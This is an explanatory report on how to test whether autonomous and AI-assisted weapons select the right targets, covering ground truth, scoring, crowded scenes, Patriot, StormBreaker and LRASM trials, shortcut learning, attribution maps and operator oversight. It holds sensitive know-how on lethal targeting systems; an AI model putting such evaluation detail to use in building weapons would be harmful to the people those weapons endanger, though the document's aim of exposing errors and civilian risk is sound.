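Testers should also change the positions of objects in the scene. Suppose a missile launcher is parked beside a shed and a bus is parked under some trees, and the drone attacks the launcher. The testers swap the two vehicles, change nothing else, and repeat the run. If the drone now attacks the bus, it was responding to the shed or to a stored position.

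Test ranges contain clues to the correct target that a battlefield wouldn't. Crews may tow the target to the same spot each time and leave fresh tracks in the sand. They may warm up its engine just before the run but leave the cars standing in for civilian traffic cold. Someone may have painted a large number on its roof. A model trained on earlier footage from the range could learn any of these clues. The simplest remedy is to treat every vehicle alike, so that the civilian cars also have fresh tracks, warm engines and numbers on their roofs.

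The developer shouldn't know the scenes in advance, for the same reason that testers withhold an independent set of images. The testers can agree with the developer on the kinds of object and terrain in the trial, then choose the layouts at random on the morning of the flights. They should include some vehicles that the developer has never filmed.

A trial can reasonably leave out towns if the written limits on the weapon's use exclude them and something enforces those limits. Otherwise it should include a town, even if someone objects that such an unusual scene is an unfair test because the user would never send the weapon there. Buses can go almost anywhere that army trucks can.

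### Recording what was there and what the system did

To score a run, testers need ground truth, which is a record, made independently of the weapon, of what every object in the scene was and where it was. If a drone's camera and recogniser supply the record, a bus that the drone mistook for a launcher will be recorded as a launcher.

A satellite receiver on each vehicle can record its position. Ordinary receivers are accurate to within a few metres, which isn't enough to distinguish vehicles parked bumper to bumper, so testers may need a correction signal to reduce the error to centimetres. An overhead camera can record objects that nobody planned for, such as a range worker's pickup. The record should also include each object's status, because it can change within a minute. For example, a tank may no longer be a valid target once its crew has climbed out with their hands up.

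Testers need to synchronise clocks as carefully as they measure positions. If the trucks in a convoy drive 30 metres apart at 15 metres a second, a two-second error in the drone's clock will cause the analysis to match each detection to the wrong truck. All the recorders should take their time from the same source, and testers can easily check that they agree by using a flash of light that every camera can see. The weapon's log should also record when the camera took each image, because the recogniser produces its answer slightly later.

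Testers then match the ground truth with five kinds of event inside the weapon:

- detection, when the software reports that something is there
- tracking, when it follows the same object from one image to the next
- classification, when it gives the object a label
- selection, when it picks one object to attack
- release, when it commands the attack

An invented run shows why they need all five.

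| Time | Weapon's log | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| 12.0 s | Detects two objects | They are a launcher and a bus |
| 14.1 s | Labels track 1 "launcher" and track 2 "bus" | Both labels are right |
| 17.8 s | Picks up both tracks again after the vehicles pass behind trees | The bus has overtaken the launcher, and track 1 now follows the bus |
| 20.3 s | Selects track 1 | Track 1 is the bus |
| 22.0 s | Commands release | The weapon hits the bus |

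The recogniser was right both times, but the tracking software confused the two vehicles behind the trees. Someone who saw only the burning bus would probably blame the recogniser and retrain it on more pictures of buses, which wouldn't fix the tracking error.

The Department of Defense calls this kind of recording cognitive instrumentation. Its autonomy guidebook recommends logging the sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision, so that engineers can trace an error to perception, reasoning or the decision itself. The developer has to build the recording equipment into the weapon, which costs money, and it can produce more data than analysts can handle. Even a full log may not explain why a model gave an object a particular label, so engineers may need other methods to find out.

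The test record should also include people's observations, if testers can match them to a time. In *Swarm control*, Flaherty describes a tool that the American company Scout AI uses in its field tests. It stores transcripts of engineers' spoken remarks and automatically aligns them with the video and vehicle data. An analyst can then use a remark such as "it's turning towards the wrong truck" to find the corresponding second in the log.

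### Scoring attacks and abstentions

Suppose testers fly a drone on 40 runs. Thirty runs include a valid target with non-targets nearby, and the other ten include only non-targets. The drone attacks at most once per run. Holding fire when no valid target is present counts as a correct abstention.

| | Attacks a valid target | Attacks something else | Doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid target present (30 runs) | 25 | 4 | 1 |
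| No valid target present (10 runs) | Not possible | 3 | 7 |

The drone hit what it aimed at in all 32 attacks, but only 25 (78%) struck a valid target. The other seven struck things it should not have attacked, and it attacked in three of the ten empty scenes. Reporting only the 32 hits would be accurate but would leave out these errors.

A single overall score would omit most of this. The drone correctly attacked or correctly held fire in 80% of runs. A drone that missed eight targets but never attacked a non-target would also score 80%, and most commanders would much prefer it. Testers should therefore publish the whole table and identify each object that was wrongly attacked.

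The 78% also depends on how often the testers left the target out, which they did in a quarter of this trial's scenes. If the drone kept the same error rates in use but encountered scenes without a target more often, a smaller share of its attacks would strike valid targets.

| Share of missions with no valid target | Share of attacks that strike a valid target |
|---|---|
| 25% | 78% |
| 50% | 66% |
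| 90% | 23% |

Ten empty scenes are also too few to estimate the rate of wrong attacks precisely, since three wrong attacks in ten scenes is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 61%. If the trial has room for more runs, empty scenes are a good use of them.

Testers need to decide how to score ambiguous runs before the first flight. If the drone selects a bus and a safety monitor stops it before it attacks, the run counts as a wrong selection that the monitor stopped, not a correct abstention. If the drone aims at a bus, misses and hits the tank beside it, the selection was still wrong. A run in which the drone attacks a bus while a tank stands nearby contains two errors, a wrong engagement and a missed target. In a group of drones, one wrong label can spread. If three drones attack the same bus because of one shared detection, testers should report both the one selection error and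 the three wrong engagements.

Testers also have to decide which runs don't count, and these decisions can change the result, as they did for StormBreaker, an American glide bomb also known as the SDB II. Between June 2018 and May 2019, the US Air Force dropped 59 of these bombs from F-15E fighters in an operational test, according to DOT&E's *SDB II* for 2019. A scoring board set aside three drops as "no tests" because of artificial conditions in the trial. It counted 11 reliability failures among the rest, so 45 of 56 bombs, or 80%, worked. DOT&E also set aside two of the failures, because ground equipment that wasn't yet in service had sent those bombs faulty guidance data, and this raised the result to 45 of 54, or 83%.

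The difference is small here, and DOT&E gave its reason. In a trial of target selection, though, the same argument could remove the most important runs, such as those in which a weapon attacks the wrong truck because someone sent it the wrong position. It seems best to keep such runs in the results for the whole system and leave them out only when scoring the recogniser. The people who decide on exclusions should do so before they know whether the weapon attacked the right object.

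### How crowded scenes change the result

Even with the error rates for each object fixed, selection gets worse as the scene fills up. Suppose a recogniser has 95% recall, so it reports 95% of the targets it sees, and a false alarm rate of 2% for each non-target. With one target in the scene, its precision, the share of its reports that are right, is

precision = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.02 × number of non-targets)

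| Non-targets in the scene | Expected false alarms | Precision | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 83% | 18% |
| 50 | 1 | 49% | 64% |
| 200 | 4 | 19% | 98% |

The recogniser is the same in every row, but its precision falls as the number of non-targets rises. It can have 98% precision when a developer tests it with one tank and one car, yet about half its reports will be wrong when a soldier uses it beside a busy car park. To keep 98% precision with 50 non-targets, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.04%.

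Precision is the share of a drone's reports that are real targets, but a drone with one warhead can attack only one of the objects it reports. If it picked one of its reports at random in the scene with 50 non-targets, it would attack the target about 60% of the time, attack a non-target about 38% of the time, and have nothing to attack the remaining 2% of the time. A drone that attacks the object with the highest score might do better or worse, depending on whether its false alarms tend to score lower than real targets. Testers can find out only by logging the score of every candidate, including those the drone did not attack.

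The calculation treats false alarms as independent, but they often won't be. Fifty taxis of the same model may all look like targets or all look harmless. Crowding can also change the error rates, because vehicles hide parts of one another. For both reasons, testers should measure performance in crowded scenes instead of estimating it from sparse ones.

Few test ranges own 50 spare vehicles, let alone 200. Testers can instead mount the weapon's sensor and software on an ordinary aircraft that carries no munitions and fly it past real traffic. The system selects targets and logs its choices but cannot attack. Ground truth is harder to collect on a public road than on a range, but analysts can check each selected object on video from a second, sharper camera.

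### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crowding contributed to two fatal errors in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March, one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The Patriot classified objects in the sky by criteria that engineers had written, not by learned ones, but testers have to look for the same kind of error when they check how a system with machine learning selects targets.

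A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence released in 2004, concluded that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The criteria in the Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado met them as it descended to land. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder but got no reply, probably because the transponder had lost power.

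Firing at test missiles would not have exposed this fault, because criteria loose enough to include a landing Tornado would also have caught every test missile, and the trial would have looked like a complete success. To find the problem, testers needed a friendly jet that descended towards the battery with its transponder off. Both conditions are realistic, since every aircraft descends to land and transponders sometimes fail, but a plan that tested them separately could have missed their combined effect.

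The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that friendly aircraft had outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, even a very good classifier would often be wrong when it reported a missile. If it caught 95% of missiles and mistook one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, about 70% of its missile reports would be correct. If it mistook one in 1,000, only about 19% would be correct. A trial with one missile and one friendly jet can't measure error rates this small, so testers also need recorded air traffic and a validated simulator.

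### Recognition under standard and extended conditions

Researchers in automatic target recognition have long distinguished two kinds of test. Under standard operating conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images. Under extended operating conditions, they differ in, for example, the viewing angle, the version of the vehicle, the direction its turret points or how much of it is hidden.

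Much of the public work uses MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that DARPA and the US Air Force collected in the 1990s. In a common standard test, the radar points down at the vehicles at 17° in the training images and 15° in the test images. Models generally do very well on this test because the two sets of images are so similar. One of the usual extended tests raises the angle to 30°. Shaya's experiments with civilian vehicles, which included a 45° change in the radar angle, were a much harder extended test.

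Both tests leave out most of the selection problem. The model usually receives a small image with one vehicle in the middle and classifies it as one of about ten types. It doesn't have to find the vehicle in a landscape, choose between several or decide that nothing there is worth attacking. Testers can still report results from standard and extended scenes separately in live trials, to show whether the weapon fails generally or only when something is unfamiliar.

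The US Army is taking its target recognition software from recorded images to live flights. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that an Army research centre has tried the software with an operational unit and plans a flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The Army trains the models on images from a range of environments to help them pick out hidden or camouflaged targets, and has used soldiers' feedback to improve the software. Soldiers can judge whether the software is useful, but they can't reliably tell how often it is wrong, because they don't know about the targets it failed to show them. The Army could measure the error rate in the Yuma flights if it records ground truth for every object on the range.

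### StormBreaker

StormBreaker is one of the few weapons with a published figure for target classification. The bomb weighs 250 pounds and carries a radar, an infrared camera and a laser sensor in its nose. In its main mode, the launching aircraft or another controller sends it the target's position and can update that position during flight. Near the end of the flight, the bomb uses its radar and infrared camera to find and identify the target. DOT&E doesn't say in its reports whether the classifier contains a learned component, but testers have to check whether the bomb chose the correct target either way.

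DOT&E's *SDB II* for 2018 says that the bomb successfully engaged its targets, and correctly classified them as wheeled or tracked, on 19 of 22 flight tests. The other three "had failures", which may or may not have been classification errors. If all three were, the results would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 32%. The 19-of-22 figure may also have been out of date, because DOT&E's *SDB II* for 2017 had already given it and the Air Force dropped 13 more bombs in the same test series between the two reports.

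Telling wheeled vehicles from tracked ones is useful when a commander wants to hit the tanks in a mixed column and leave the trucks. It doesn't separate military from civilian vehicles, because a school bus and a missile launcher both have wheels, and a bulldozer has tracks like a tank. Even a bomb that always told wheels from tracks correctly could attack the wrong vehicle if the position it received was slightly off and a similar vehicle stood nearby.

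The later part of that series came closer to properly testing target selection. The targets manoeuvred, stopped and started again, and testers added more decoys and "confuser" vehicles to make classification harder. Of 31 bombs, 25 succeeded and six failed. DOT&E didn't report separate results for the scenes with decoys, so readers can't tell whether the bombs chose the correct targets in those scenes. The operational test that followed showed that the bomb could abort on command and avoid striking targets in an exclusion zone, two ways of holding fire that testers should check in any weapon.

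The programme also carried the bomb's seeker on aircraft past targets more than 2,260 times, in varied terrain and weather, without releasing a bomb. Such flights let testers collect evidence on target selection without using up weapons. But DOT&E reports only that the seeker ran for 483 hours without a failure, which measures reliability. The programme may have counted how often the seeker picked the right object, but these reports don't include that number. DOT&E judged the programme's simulator adequate for modelling the bomb's movement in flight, but didn't make a similar judgement about how it modelled targets, for which it lacked data on modern small boats.

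DOT&E's *Small Diameter Bomb Increment II (SDB II)*, from its report for the 2024 fiscal year, says that safety rules on land ranges kept the bomb from flying as far as its requirements demand. This matters for target selection because a longer flight gives the target more time to move and other vehicles more time to arrive. In that year's two successful operational tests, the bombs performed as expected against one static and one moving target on land. Seven attempts at two more tests over the sea failed, mostly because of bad weather and wrong encryption keys. DOT&E also reported an anomaly in the targeting software during a separate developmental test but didn't describe it. The Navy has since declared the bomb operational on the F/A-18E/F, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Navy Declares IOC for Small Diameter Bomb*.

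### LRASM

The American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) has a harder selection task. After launch, it flies to a set point and uses its own sensors to find and identify an enemy ship. Shipping lanes carry tankers, ferries and fishing boats, and a ship can sail a long way while the missile is in the air.

There is little public evidence on how well the missile chooses its target. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* for 2020 describes a 2017–2019 assessment of the original version as having "limited operational realism". DOT&E recommended testing the next version under the full range of expected conditions, but that hadn't happened by late 2024. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* for 2024 describes a four-missile salvo at a moving target in March 2024 and a single shot in July, all under "benign" conditions. The missiles could hit the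 target in those conditions, but DOT&E had too little data to judge whether the weapon was effective. The Navy had put this version into service in November 2023, before the dedicated operational test began.

Simulated trials used more realistic conditions and would be a sensible way to add neutral ships. But DOT&E said the live shots needed more realistic threats to provide better data for validating the simulator. If every live shot takes place on an uncluttered sea, testers can't check the simulator's results for a crowded sea against live data.

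The July shot also shows why testers need to rehearse the recording. The shot was meant to measure the damage from a live warhead, but instrument problems kept the testers from getting the data. With the same fault in a trial of target selection, they would have a sunken ship but no record of which other ships the missile had evaluated as possible targets.

DOT&E puts its detailed LRASM findings in classified reports, so the missile may have passed demanding trials that outsiders can't see. There is a fair case for secrecy, because an enemy who knew which ships confuse the missile could make its own ships resemble them. A count of correct attacks, wrong attacks and abstentions would reveal much less, and it would let legislators and allies judge whether anyone had tested target selection.

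### Two demonstrations in 2026

Company and government demonstrations get more publicity than test reports but often reveal less. In February 2026, Scout AI released a video of its Fury software directing a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes the sequence. Someone typed or spoke an order, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters turned it into a plan and passed tasks to smaller models on the vehicles. The ground vehicle drove to its position and released the drones. One of them found an unarmed truck and blew it up.

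Scout AI (2026) says that a drone "identifies the target vehicle", but does not mention any other vehicles, any runs without a target, or any errors. If the target truck was the only vehicle there, the drone would have succeeded by attacking any vehicle it saw. A single success is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. The demonstration does show that the system can carry out every step from order to explosion on real hardware. This is useful to know at this stage, as the company expected to need at least another year of development.

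The accounts also differ on who chose the target. Jacobs writes that the strike happened without real-time human intervention. Scout AI says that the commander approved the plan beforehand and that an operator supervised throughout. Both could be true if nobody needed to step in. For scoring, it matters whether the commander approved an attack on that particular truck or on any target that matched the order, because in the second case the software chose the target.

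Orders in ordinary language need their own test scenes. If the order is to attack the red truck beside the barn, testers should try it in scenes with two red trucks, with a red truck beside a different barn, and with no red truck. The correct response in each scene may be to hold fire and ask.

DARPA held its demonstration on 15 October 2026 at Fort Knox in Kentucky, with four driverless off-road vehicles. According to *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026), while the others waited, one vehicle climbed a hill, spotted a possible target halfway up and stopped. Two more moved forward in support. A simulated rocket then hit a target about 300 yards away. The accounts are unclear about whether this was the object the first vehicle had spotted.

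In DARPA's test at Fort Knox, autonomous vehicles searched for, detected and tracked targets, but an operator "has to approve any type of engagement", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. The operator received each detection as a cropped picture from the vehicle, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*. For a system like this, testers should score the detections before the operator sees them. If they score only the approved attacks, a poor recogniser can look good because a careful operator rejected its mistakes. They also need ground truth for the whole hillside, because the operator gets no picture of a target that the software missed.

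DARPA wanted to explore how a unit might use such vehicles and what technical problems would come up, so one find and one hit may have been enough. Those results don't show how many other objects the vehicles examined or how often they flagged a rock or a parked car. DARPA planned a further test with soldiers for December 2026. Adding a few civilian vehicles and some runs with no enemy on the hill would cost little and would produce the first figures on how well DARPA's vehicles choose targets.

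## Checking why the system chose that target

A drone can attack the right vehicle for a reason unrelated to the vehicle itself. Suppose 95% of a developer's tank pictures show fresh tracks in the sand, and only 5% of the other pictures do. A program that reported a tank whenever it found tracks would be right about 95% of the pictures. The training labels don't indicate that the program should look for the tank rather than the tracks.

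The program would miss a tank that left no tracks on a paved road, and might attack a tractor that left tracks in a field. A parking place can mislead a model in the same way, for example if missile launchers in the training images usually stand beside a certain kind of shed. Researchers call this reliance on irrelevant cues shortcut learning.

New test images may not expose a shortcut, because they often come from the same collection as the training images and contain the same cue. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a detector meant to tell real photographs from generated ones. All the real photographs had passed through one service's image processing, and all the generated ones through another's. The researchers had separated their training and test images correctly, but the detector could still use traces of the processing in both sets.

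### A documented case in radar images

The best-known example of a shortcut is probably fiction. In the usual version, an army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, then discovered that it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces published versions back to 1992 without finding an original source. The versions differ on whose tanks they were, where the photographs came from and how anyone noticed the mistake.

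The story may have grown out of a question asked at a talk in the 1960s about a network that detected tanks. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending the talk and suggesting that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. A 1964 paper from an American project on tanks in aerial photographs reports no such failure.

Shaya trained networks on the MSTAR radar images after blanking out the military vehicles, leaving only a frame 16 pixels wide around the edge of each image. A network still named the correct vehicle type 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya repeated the experiment on a newer set of images covering 40 civilian vehicle types.

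| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Surroundings blanked out | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles (MSTAR) | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| Civilian vehicles, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| Civilian vehicles, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Removing the background from new scenes improved the network's performance by eight percentage points, because what it had learned about backgrounds was causing errors there. Most of the drop in performance remained, so it had other causes.

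Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input, so the 73.3% shows that the surroundings contain enough information to identify the vehicle, not how much an ordinary network relies on them. An earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, comes closer to measuring that reliance. They tested a network trained on whole images and altered only the test images. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the surroundings and to 27% without the vehicle. Blanking out part of an image can cause errors regardless of what was removed, so some of each drop may come from the blanking itself.

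According to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023), the people who collected the images often took all those of one vehicle type against the same background. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) points to another cue, the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's, which was similar in the training and test images. Varying that ratio at random reduced the background's influence, but large models still learned to use the background.

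Shaya found that first training a model on about 180,000 radar images did not make it rely less on the shortcut. The model matched the ordinary network's 99.1% on whole MSTAR images, but with the vehicles blanked out it scored 79.2%, about six points higher than the ordinary network. A buyer who compared only the whole-image scores would have found no difference between the two.

### Paired trials

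The most direct way to find out whether a cue matters is to change only that cue. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends a version of this, called metamorphic testing, for learned components. Testers make a change that should alter the output in a known way, or not at all, and check whether the system responds as expected. They don't need to know the correct output for either scene, only how the two outputs should compare.

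| What testers change | What they keep | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| They move the tank to new ground | The tank | The drone still selects it |
| They replace the tank with a bus | The ground, including the tracks | The drone holds fire |
| They rake out the tracks | The tank and the rest of the scene | The drone still selects the tank |

Suppose testers fly 20 runs with each combination of vehicle and ground, and count the attacks.

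| | Fresh tracks | No tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 19 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Bus | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

If the trial had included only tanks with fresh tracks on the ground and buses without them, the drone would have been right in 38 of 40 runs, or 95%. Over all four combinations of vehicle and ground, it was right in 61 of 80, or 76%. The drone does respond to the vehicle, since it attacks tanks more often than buses whether or not there are tracks. But tracks also make an attack on either vehicle much more likely, and the eight attacks on buses with fresh tracks would be the most serious finding of the trial.

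Pairing the runs makes the comparison more sensitive. Testers fly the two versions of a scene one after the other, so that the light and dust are nearly the same, and choose at random which version comes first. In eight pairs, for example, the drone might attack the tank only when there are tracks, while in no pair does it attack only when there are none. If the tracks made no difference, a split that uneven in either direction would occur less than 1% of the time.

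Even so, testers can't repeat a live scene exactly, so some of the system's answers will change even when testers have changed nothing. Testers can estimate how often this happens by running a few pairs of trials with no deliberate change. Removing a cue can also add a new one. Raking away tracks, for example, leaves sand that looks different from untouched sand, so testers should rake a similar patch in the runs that keep the tracks. Editing stored images causes the same problem, because a blank square or a digitally repaired background is unlike anything in an ordinary picture.

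Testers can run thousands of paired trials in a simulator or on edited images, then confirm the largest effects with a few live drone flights. Paired trials deserve more weight than the other methods in this section because they measure what the weapon does when the cue changes, without relying on a theory of how the model works.

Their main weakness is that somebody has to suspect a cue, such as the shed, before testers can move it. Shaya's method helps because if a model scores well on images without vehicles, testers know that the surroundings give away the answer, even if they don't yet know how. According to Shaya, this requires two extra training runs per setting, one with only the background and one with only the vehicle. Testers would need the developer's training data and the location of the vehicle in each image.

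### Internal logging

A paired trial can show that removing the tracks makes the drone ignore a tank, but not where in the system the change occurs. Internal logging, also called cognitive instrumentation, can often narrow that down.

| What the log shows | Where the error arose |
|---|---|
| The tank is a white smear in the camera image | Sensing |
| The image is sharp, but the label is "rock" | Classification |
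| The label is "tank", but the drone selects something else | Planning |

Only the middle row points to the recogniser. In the top row, the sun may have moved and dazzled the camera. The Department of Defense says in its autonomy guidebook that such logs can help distinguish coding errors, poor algorithms, too little training data and faulty sensors. Each of these problems needs a different repair.

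Logging can also reveal a shortcut before it causes a failure. Suppose the recogniser reports a tank when its score is above 0.5. It gives the tank a score of 0.93 with tracks and 0.61 without them. The drone attacks both times, so the count of attacks shows no difference, but the log shows that the tracks raise the score considerably. In haze, or at a greater distance, the lower score might fall below the threshold.

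The guidebook recommends combining logging with deliberate changes to the scene, but says that tools for doing this are lacking. Developers also tend to remove diagnostic equipment before a system enters service. The AI guidebook advises them to consider keeping it, despite the extra weight, power and cooling, because retraining can change a model's performance unpredictably. It compares the equipment to an aircraft's flight recorder.

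A system's log is weaker evidence of why it chose a target than a paired trial is, because the log doesn't show which features of the image produced a score.

### Attribution maps

Attribution maps are meant to fill that gap. They colour an image according to how much each part influenced the model's output. The simplest kind, a saliency map, measures how sharply the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter:

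importance of a pixel = size of (change in score / small change in that pixel)

Other methods work on larger patches. Grad-CAM uses signals from inside the network to produce a coarse heat map. LIME alters parts of the image many times and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores, so it doesn't need access to the model's parameters. If the bright area on the map covers the sand and not the tank, the testers have reason to suspect a shortcut.

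Testers first need to know whether a saliency map is faithful, meaning that it highlights what the model uses. Judging this by eye is unreliable. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a viewer may reject a map that correctly highlights a shortcut because they expected to see the object. A viewer can just as easily accept an unfaithful map, since one that outlines a tank looks convincing even if an edge-detection program could have produced it.

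Researchers therefore plant a shortcut in the training data and check whether the saliency map highlights it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model trained on pictures of cars and cats, with a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the corner of every car picture. The model learned to rely on the square. In test images with the square, the brightest point of the saliency map fell inside it 96% of the time, and the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map did so 100% of the time.

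This looks like a success, but a white square might attract a map even if the model ignored it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested that possibility. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the collection:

- a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful clue
- a watermark on half of each, which made it useless
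- no watermark at all

They trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their score for separating cats from dogs (on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being a clue.

The researchers then made maps with five popular methods and measured how much importance each gave to the watermarked area. A faithful method should have highlighted the watermark far more for networks that had learned to use it. But all five highlighted it for every group, including networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance given to that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%. The maps also resembled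 the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model at all.

For a weapon, this means that a bright patch over some tracks may show only that tracks have sharp edges. Clark and colleagues didn't include Grad-CAM in the watermark test, but the cars-and-cats experiment gives some reason to think it does better. On pictures without the white square, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell in the corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the saliency map. The corner was empty, so Grad-CAM's map was probably reflecting what the model had learned rather than anything in the picture.

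But *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found the opposite in a similar test. A model trained with an artificial patch often mistook sheep for cows when the patch was missing. Grad-CAM could not highlight the patch because it wasn't in the image. The researchers had to trace the error to the training images that had most influenced it. Testers investigating why a system missed a tank could face the same difficulty if the system relied on a cue that was absent from the scene.

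Older tests were discouraging too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some maps can change little when a model's parameters change. Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels that maps ranked highest and retrained the models. Several methods did little better than a random ranking at finding the pixels that mattered.

Maps seem most useful when people already know what to look for. In one experiment, described in the essay on the tank legend, researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. After seeing LIME's explanations, almost all the participants worked out what was wrong. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) found that maps and similar tools could reveal a visible cue the user already knew about, but couldn't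 reliably reveal an unknown one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion about some methods. The disagreement matters for weapons because paired trials are likely to miss unknown cues.

Newer methods try to deal with this in other ways. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups the maps from a whole dataset by recurring pattern, so an analyst can look at a few groups instead of thousands of images. Other methods estimate how much a model relies on concepts that people can name, such as wheels or a gun barrel. *ICON decomposition* (2026) used one of these methods to audit networks after adding an artificial microscope mark to some training images. The early layers of a network trained without the mark still responded to it, so finding a cue inside a network doesn't prove that the network's answer depends on it.

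Concept methods can also be unfaithful. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trained a separate classifier at each level. As the classifiers relied more on the block, a faithful method should have given real concepts less weight. TCAV, one such concept method, followed this change weakly on one dataset (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be perfect) and moved in the wrong direction on another (−0.42). Another method, PCBM, had a correlation of −0.84 on one of these datasets, partly because it gave concepts very large weights when the classifier relied entirely on the block.

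Testers can run similar checks on their own recogniser by training one copy with a planted cue of known strength and another without it, then comparing the two copies' maps. A result for one model may not apply to another, since *Explaining AI-Image Detection* found that no mapping method passed its checks on one version of a detector and most passed on another. Until a method has passed on the weapon's own model, its maps are best used for choosing which paired trials to run. For example, if a map highlights the tracks, testers can rake them out and fly again.

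### Whether a weapon has to be explainable

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take precautions such as verifying the target. Some lawyers doubt that attackers can meet these duties with a weapon whose choices nobody can explain.

In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that a commander can't properly verify a target without knowing what information led the system to select it and how the system weighed that information. Sullivan also objects that recent policy has moved away from explainability. NATO's revised AI strategy set no goals for it, and the 2023 political declaration on military AI asks for transparent methods and documentation but not for a model that people can understand. In *Algorithmic fog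 of war* (2021), Kwik and Van Engers argue that a lack of transparency can lead to violations of the law.

By contrast, Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that for simple autonomous weapons, it may be enough for soldiers to know when the weapon will work and when it won't. They don't need to know why, just as they don't need to be able to repair it. With more complex AI, soldiers could learn to predict its behaviour by working closely with it, as they do with animals in combat roles. Wood adds that explanations mainly help designers and fault investigators, and might make users trust a system too much.

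Sullivan's argument is strongest when the software has to make a legal judgement. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting can lose protection from attack, but the US Navy's legal handbook, which Sullivan quotes, says that international law has no definition of direct participation. Testers would have no agreed answer to score the software against, so an error rate couldn't settle whether it was lawful. The same problem arises when software has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

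The argument is weaker for a drone that only recognises missile launchers, because whether an object is a launcher is a matter of fact, and the commander can weigh the likely harm before sending the drone. An explanation also might not help much. If a commander approved an attack because a heat map outlined the launcher, the map could have been tracing the launcher's edges without showing why the system chose the target. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) notes that models with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as models without them.

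Wood's argument depends on users being able to predict the weapon's behaviour, but a shortcut can make them confident in a wrong prediction. The imaginary drone that was right in 38 of 40 runs would have seemed very predictable to anyone who had only watched it attack tanks with fresh tracks. Wood and Rebera (2026) acknowledge part of this problem in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, noting that users who don't know what causes a system's mistakes may be unable to set sensible limits on where to use it.

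Wood and Rebera propose relying more on trained human judgement. They imagine a system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who checks the video can catch the mistake, but the same system in an autonomous weapon might attack before anyone catches it. Good judgement still helps a commander decide whether to launch such a weapon, but the commander can't correct a wrong label after the radio link has failed.

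For weapons that recognise physical objects, measured behaviour seems to be enough in principle, provided that the trials separate the target from the cues that usually accompany it and the force uses the weapon only in conditions like those tested. Testers therefore need evidence about why the weapon chooses its targets, but the weapon doesn't have to produce an explanation. For software that judges what people are doing or how much an attack is worth, neither behaviour scores nor current attribution maps are enough, so a person should make those judgements.

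## Testing the operator together with the weapon

With many weapons, recognition software nominates an object as a target, and an operator approves or rejects it. The software's error rate alone doesn't show how often the weapon will attack the wrong thing, because that also depends on which errors the operator catches.

Testing the operator and the software separately doesn't measure how well they work together. An operator who can tell a bus from a missile launcher in an unlabelled picture may be less careful once the software has labelled it "launcher". This is an example of automation bias, which means relying too much on automated advice. The operator and the software may also make mistakes on the same pictures.

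Operators can also reject correct information. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The paper says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

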